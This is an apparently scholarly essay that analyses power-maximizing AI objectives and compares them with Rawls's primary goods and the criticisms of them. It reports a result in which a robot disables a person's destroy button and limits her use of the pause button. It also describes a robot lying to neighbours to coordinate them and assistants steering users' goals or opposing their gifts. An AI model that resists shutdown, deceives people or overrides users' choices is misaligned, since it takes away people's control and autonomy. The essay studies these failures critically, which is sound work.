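In the least welcome of the proved results, the robot decides whether a person can pause or destroy it. For most settings, it disables the destroy button, because its help gives her more power than she would have alone and destroying it would end that help permanently. It leaves the pause button working unless she would use it too often or relies on the robot too much.

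Heitzig and Potham give an example in which a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without. The robot leaves the pause button working only if she would keep it paused for less than about one step in eleven. That figure seems to come from an error in the proof, which raises the number of bits to a power, whereas the formula for long-term power raises 2 to a multiple of the number of bits. With the formula as defined, and ξ and η both 1, the limit is about one step in a thousand. If the robot's help is worth only 2 bits, the limit is about one step in three. The limit is therefore lowest for the people who depend most on the robot, and the robot leaves the button working for anyone who would never press it.

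Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines a person's power as what she can still guarantee whatever an adviser says, assuming that her own choices ignore its advice. He proves that, under certain conditions, this power can only stay the same or fall as she follows the advice more often. Heitzig and Potham, by contrast, calculate her capabilities on the assumption that the robot behaves as planned, so its help counts as part of her power. They suggest correcting for this by building into the robot's predictions a small chance that it will break down or turn against people. The robot would then have less reason to let anyone depend on it, though they don't rework the button example with this change.

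Their other predictions are conjectures without formal analysis. They predict some welcome behavior, such as following social norms, sharing resources fairly evenly and withholding the means of self-harm from people likely to use them. But they expect that the robot might accidentally gain power for itself. If it does research and tells people everything it finds, only the robot may be able to understand some of the findings. They call it debatable whether this is a problem when people's power is growing too.

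They also think the robot might deceive people about each other. Suppose two neighbours would each help to clear a shared road only if the other did, and each expects the other to stay at home. A robot could get the road cleared by telling each that the other has already agreed. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty on the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot's model predicts. That would discourage the lie, but here the lie would lead both neighbours to help, as each expected of the other, so the final gap might be small.

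There is little experimental evidence for the measure. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a simulated person stood behind a locked door on a small grid, with every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, a robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that a program can learn from the measure, but opening the door would also raise channel capacity, so the test doesn't show which of the two is better. The 2026 version contains no experiment and leaves validation to a companion paper.

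### The towns and the partner again

How much the measure favours mobile people depends on γₕ. Suppose a woman with a car can reach each of seven other towns in one step, and her neighbour needs five steps for each by bus. With γₕ at 0.99, the driver has 2.97 bits and the neighbour 2.87. With γₕ at 0.5, the driver has 1.46 bits and the neighbour 0.01. A patient assistant, with the higher γₕ, would hardly distinguish between them, but an impatient one would treat the neighbour as nearly powerless.

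For a single evening, the half-reliable duet partner again gives the musician 0.32 bits, the same as on channel capacity. The match is a coincidence, since a partner who comes nine times in ten gives her 0.86 bits on this measure and 0.76 on channel capacity. If she can try again every evening and γₕ is 0.99, the half-reliable partner gives her 0.97 bits and a perfectly reliable one 0.99. The bias against relying on other people therefore almost disappears when she can keep trying, but it remains for things that happen once, such as a wedding or a last visit.

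The carer's score still depends on whether designers treat her devotion as a goal or a habit, and buying a meal still lowers a person's score on balance at ordinary discount rates. Any single score will have some bias of this kind. Oberman ranks one person above another only if she can bring about every future the other can, and that test can't rank a wealthy person who can't leave the house against a poor one who can travel. Ranking them requires a further judgement, and in Heitzig and Potham's measure, much of that judgement lies in the list of goals. The wealthy person scores higher if the list has eight goods and four towns, and the traveller scores higher if it has four goods and eight towns.

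### Who writes the list of goals

Heitzig and Potham expect designers to draw the list from what language models have learned about people in general, without data on any individual. They acknowledge that a list that divides some goals much more finely than others can distort the result or let someone manipulate it. Suppose the list contains "free from pain" once and thirty towns by name. A woman in pain who can't leave home has 0 bits. A cure gives her 1 bit and a rail pass gives her 4.95, if neither affects the other goals.

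Their alternative is to drop the separate list and count every state as a goal, or every possible course of events where the same state can come about in different ways. Nobody can then add extra towns, but the board of seven useless switches scores highly again. If only the four places a person might want to go are goals, free movement between them scores higher than the board. If every course of events is a goal and delay doesn't matter, the board scores 9.19 bits and free movement 4.81. The designers can write a list that reflects their own idea of what people want, or they can derive the goals from the state description and reward control over things nobody wants. I don't see a third option that stays goal-agnostic.

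Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues don't claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself. They say a companion manuscript examines how the choice of goals in such an objective can be gamed.

An inaccurate model of human behaviour can mislead the assistant in the same way. Suppose the assistant estimates a person's β at 5 when the true value is 3. It will offer her about 147 options and credit her with 5.2 bits, but she will find the one she wants 12% of the time, which gives her 1.1 bits. Heitzig and Potham call such errors "wishful thinking" and ask for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the whole system fail. They want it to cover how designers train the world model, how finely the model divides the world and which goals the designers choose. They also say that tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings are crucial.

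### Adding what the assistant has learned

Heitzig and Potham suggest combining their measure with goal inference, so that the assistant weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it. The list of goals would matter less under this approach.

For the school-leaver who plays the cello, equal weights on the four options give the university 1.58 bits more than the music college. If the assistant is 70% sure that she wants music, the college scores 1.22 bits more. If designers made the assistant forget quickly, it might end up halfway between these weights, at 47.5% for music, and would still favour the university. The speed of learning can therefore decide whether her ten years of practice change the assistant's choice.

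The weighted version also gives the assistant a new reason to influence her. Suppose she definitely wants to be a musician and has an even chance of succeeding. With ζ at 2, persuading her to want a job she is sure to get raises her score by 2 bits, provided the assistant judges her future by the goals she will have then. With fixed equal weights, her actual goals don't enter the score, so changing them wouldn't raise it. Designers could remove the incentive by making the assistant judge later years by her present goals, but it would then resist helping her with new goals she had adopted for good reasons.

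An appendix to the 2026 paper describes another combination, in which the assistant uses goal inference to choose what to do and the power measure only to set limits. It may take an action if people's expected long-term power would be at least as high as if their present combined power continued forever. It could then help the school-leaver with music without showing that a musician has more options than an accountant. But if a woman is about to spend her last coin on a meal, and nothing else will raise anyone's power, every action open to the assistant may lead to less power than she has now. Heitzig and Potham note that constraints of this kind can be impossible to satisfy. The designers would have to decide how much power a person may give up before the assistant stops helping her.

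## The earlier dispute over Rawls's primary goods

Designers who write one list of goals for everybody face a problem that political philosophers debated in the 1970s. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) wanted to judge social arrangements without relying on any particular view of how to live, so he proposed comparing the means each arrangement gives people for pursuing almost any plan. Critics answered that those means suit some plans much better than others.

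### Means for any plan

Rawls imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know whether they will be rich or poor, what talents they will have or what they will want from life. To give them a basis for choosing, he supplies a list of primary goods, which he presumes any rational person wants more of, whatever else she wants. These include rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect.

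Like empowerment, primary goods stand in for goals that nobody has specified. Rawls defended them with general facts about human life, while supporters of empowerment can also cite Turner and colleagues' theorem.

Rawls ranks the basic liberties above income, so no pay rise makes up for losing freedom of worship. In an empowerment score, any good can compensate for any other. Suppose an employer offers a woman a choice of four flats if she stops attending her mosque. Being able to attend or stay away gives her 1 bit of empowerment and the choice of flats gives her 2, so an assistant maximizing her empowerment would favour the deal.

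### A bias towards individual plans

In "The Limits of Individualism" (1972), Michael Teitelman accused Rawls of circular reasoning. Rawls describes the people behind the veil of ignorance as separate individuals who each want more for themselves, so they predictably choose a society suited to such individuals.

In "Rawls on Justice" (1973), Thomas Nagel argued that primary goods are not equally valuable for every idea of a good life. They help someone who wants to follow her own path more than someone who thinks people can live well only in a certain kind of society. Nagel concluded that the veil of ignorance is unfair to the second person, because it hides the convictions that would have led her to choose differently.

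Adina Schwartz made a similar argument about money in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973). According to Piper's summary in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Rawls's assumption that people prefer more primary goods would contribute to a society based on the desire for more wealth. Someone who then discovered that she was a socialist would find that society unacceptable.

Giving each person more options can damage a life that people have to share. Suppose twenty families farm together and own everything in common, and the farm needs all of them. If each family has a 99% chance of staying through the year, the chance that all twenty stay is 82%. Then better-paid work becomes available elsewhere, which gives every family another option but lowers its chance of staying to 95%. The chance that all twenty stay, as the farm requires, falls to 36%.

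Piper points out that these objections assume the people behind the veil are the same people who later live in the society. Otherwise nobody could find herself a socialist and regret her choice. A defender of Rawls could reject the assumption and treat the veil as a way of reasoning rather than something anyone lives through. Supporters of empowerment can't use this defence, because an assistant's user already has her convictions and only the assistant is behind the veil.

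### Refusing what one doesn't want

Rawls had answered part of the objection in 1971. He accepted that some people might not want more primary goods, for religious or other reasons, but replied that nobody would have to take more than they wanted.

This works reasonably well for a citizen. Suppose the woman with ten coins wants to give nine of them to a neighbour who has one. Rawls's institutions give officials no reason to stop her, but an assistant that maximizes her empowerment has one, because the gift lowers her score from 8.16 bits to 2 (ignoring the order of purchases).

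Counting the neighbour's empowerment as well only partly solves this. The two start and end with the same total, 10.16 bits, because they have swapped places. The total is highest, at 12.20 bits, if she gives away four or five coins. An assistant maximizing the sum would therefore support her generosity up to about the halfway point and oppose it after that, even if she had decided to live in poverty.

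The reply doesn't help the twenty families even without an assistant, because each family can turn down better-paid work for itself but not for the other nineteen. If each family had an assistant that kept finding it better offers, the farm would survive only as long as all twenty kept refusing.

Rawls rejected a tax on natural talent, even though it might reduce inequality, because he valued the freedom to refuse. He objected that the tax would force able people into jobs that paid enough to cover it, and that they might then be unable to afford worthy vocations with low pay. An AI assistant maximizing empowerment could create similar pressure. Suppose a gifted surgeon has 6 bits of empowerment in her present work, a shop assistant has 2, and either woman would have 1 as a nun. The AI counts a loss of 5 bits if the surgeon enters a convent and only 1 if the shop assistant does, so it has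 more reason to discourage the more talented woman.

### Wealth held in common

In "Fairness to Goodness" (1975), Rawls replied that wealth need not be private. Members of a religious body have some control over its property, and university faculty have some control over the university's funds. A person who wants a communal life can therefore want more wealth in a communal form. This is a good answer to Schwartz's socialist, provided the measure properly credits people with what they control together.

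Empowerment gives very little to people who make decisions together. Suppose 21 people own a hall and vote each week on which of two ways to use it. If the others are equally likely to vote either way, one member's vote changes the result about 18% of the time and carries only 0.02 bits of information about the outcome. The other votes count as noise, like the judgement of the friend who sometimes refuses to drive. If the members divided the hall into 21 private rooms, each with two possible uses, each member would have 1 bit of empowerment.

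Scoring the group jointly doesn't remove the difference, since the members together have 1 bit from the shared hall and 21 bits from the private rooms. Some groups would be glad to have the rooms, but if the members value deciding together, an assistant maximizing either score still has a reason to help them stop. The charge of individualism is therefore stronger against this formula than against Rawls, who can count common property at its full value.

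### What citizens need

Rawls later changed his justification for the list. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), he tried to correct the impression that a liberal theory of justice is arbitrarily biased in favour of individualism. He now said that primary goods are what people need as free and equal citizens, which may differ from what they want. He did not try to balance the religions and philosophies that people happen to hold. He thought the list had to be fair to citizens but did not have to help every way of life equally.

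The reply relies on a particular idea of a person. Rawls's citizens can act from a sense of justice, and they can form, revise and pursue their own ideas of a good life. Liberty of conscience is on the list partly because people need it for the second of these abilities. Rawls (1975), in *A Kantian Conception of Equality*, said openly that any conception of justice expresses a conception of the person. His readers therefore know that to reject the list, they would have to reject his idea of a person.

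An objective based on channel capacity also implies a view of what a person is, even if its designers never wrote it down. It treats her as a source of actions who is better off when more of the future depends on what she does. It counts her ability to break a promise as an option but ignores her reasons for keeping it. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that would work for any agent, so they did not need to describe human beings, but designers who use it to decide how to treat people do. Heitzig and Potham meet this need better because they publish their axioms, but those axioms mostly determine how to add up goals. The claim that an assistant should judge a person's situation by the goals she could attain needs a separate defence.

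Rawls's appeal to need also limits what institutions may do. For religious groups that want to bring up their children apart from the modern world, he would require an education that teaches the children their civil rights, including that leaving the faith is not a crime, and prepares them to support themselves and cooperate fairly with others. He admitted with regret that this might in effect lead some of them towards a more liberal way of life, but he accepted that result. An assistant that maximized the empowerment of a girl from such a group would have no such stopping point. Once she had learned one trade, a second would add 1 bit, and two more would add another. Her parents would therefore have a complaint against the assistant that they wouldn't have against the schooling Rawls requires.

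### Whether impossibility is an excuse

Rawls's most general reply, first made to Nagel in 1975, was that no society has room for every way of life. A religion that can survive only by controlling the state and persecuting others will die out in a free country, and its disappearance doesn't show that the country is unjust. He later borrowed Isaiah Berlin's view that every social world involves some loss. Since neutrality of effect is impossible, a theory of justice can't fail merely for lacking it.

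Every assistant will make some lives easier than others, as supporters of empowerment could point out, so they can't be faulted just for building one that does. But they still have to justify which lives their assistant makes easier, and by how much.

Rawls did not treat the impossibility of neutrality as a complete defence either. He said a liberal society would be unjustly biased if unjust conditions allowed only individualistic ways of life to last in it, or led them to crowd out religious and communal associations. He therefore had to argue that the background conditions, including people's liberties and opportunities, were fair. An assistant's designers would have to defend their state description, horizon and weights in the same way. They can also change these settings far more easily than a country can change its constitution, so impossibility is a weaker excuse for them. If a small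 change to the reward would let an assistant help with a gift instead of opposing it, its designers can't blame the opposition on the limits of neutrality.

Rawls also restricted where his principles apply. *The Basic Structure as Subject* makes society's main institutions the first subject of justice, because they assign rights and duties and shape how people divide the benefits of cooperation. Hodgson (2020), in *Why the Basic Structure?*, lists the constitution, the economic and legal systems and, more contentiously, the family. When a critic imagined parents and children applying the two principles of justice to one another at home, Rawls replied that the principles were not meant for that. In his view, institutions should keep background conditions fair so that people can run their own lives.

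A household assistant works within the part of life that Rawls left to individuals. A pension law may give a woman an income without deciding how she spends it, whereas an assistant may help her weigh up each purchase. A list of all-purpose means may be good enough for dividing resources among millions of strangers but a poor guide to what one of them should do with her share.

This distinction would matter less if one company supplied the same assistant to a hundred million people. If the assistant led 1% of them not to have a child they would otherwise have had, it would have changed a million lives. The company could not defend its objective by saying that each assistant serves only one person. Its choices would affect people on the same scale as a public institution's, but without the public argument that Rawls thought institutions needed.

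### Equal means and unequal abilities

Amartya Sen objected in his lecture "Equality of What?" (1979) that people with the same means can differ greatly in what they are able to do. Suppose two women each have £20 a week for one trip. One can take the bus to any of eight places. The other uses a wheelchair, the buses have no ramps, and £20 will pay for an adapted taxi to only two of those places. Sen proposed comparing people by their basic capabilities, such as being able to dress themselves, get about, hold a job and take part in the life of their community.

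Rawls answered that his list already took account of the capabilities people need as free and equal citizens. He also thought it could allow for illness. Two people can have the same entitlement to health care over their lives, even if one falls ill and receives much more of it. Legislators can set the level of care once they know how common various illnesses are and how much treatment costs. But he set aside the case of people whose disabilities are so severe that they can never take part in social cooperation in the usual way, and Sen's objection matters a great deal for them.

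Empowerment does better than a list of goods here. The bus passenger has 3 bits of empowerment and the wheelchair user has 1, a difference that their incomes don't show. An assistant working for the wheelchair user would have a reason to campaign for ramps. Heitzig and Potham's measure can also detect this difference.

Rawls doubted that anyone could measure the full range of people's capabilities in practice, and the rough approximations researchers use for empowerment give his doubt some support. Even a perfect calculation of empowerment wouldn't show which abilities are basic. If the wheelchair user has sixteen television channels and can't dress herself, gaining the ability to dress herself adds 1 bit of empowerment, the same as subscribing to sixteen more channels. Sen chose abilities that people have good reason to want. Designers who followed him would have to make the same kind of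 choice, and their objective would no longer be neutral about what people do with their options.

### Offers, ceilings and strangers

Rawls's replies could work better for assistants that only offer options and never resist a decision, because their users can refuse power much as a citizen can. When the woman with ten coins wants to give nine away, such an assistant could tell her that this would leave her four possible purchases instead of 286, and then make the transfer. Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant already works much like this.

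An offer can still influence people through what it leaves out. If the assistant ranks the ways a user could use her money by how much power they leave her, a large gift will always appear near the bottom. She can still make the gift, but she may have to think of it herself.

Designers could also reward empowerment only up to a sufficient level. Similarly, Rawls's theory doesn't require a society's economy to grow forever. Once the society has established just institutions and can maintain them, its net saving may fall to zero. This weakens Schwartz's objection that Rawls's assumptions commit people to wanting more and more wealth.

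Suppose an assistant receives no extra reward once a person has 3 bits. The woman with ten coins could give away eight and still have 3.32 bits, so the assistant would have a reason to object only to the ninth. If the surgeon entered the convent, the assistant would lose 2 bits of reward instead of 5. The ceiling would reduce the conflict for both women without removing it. Designers would also have to justify setting it at 3 bits, with the kind of argument Rawls thought a social minimum needs. He held that the right minimum depends on what equal citizens owe one another and that facts about biological need can't settle it.

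The comparison with Rawls works best for machines that serve strangers in public places. A robot that keeps the ramps and doors clear at a railway station encounters thousands of people for a few seconds each. It has little chance to learn their goals, and nearly all of them need to get through. It would still have to be fair to people who want to use the same door, but it has no influence over what they do with their money or whom they live with.
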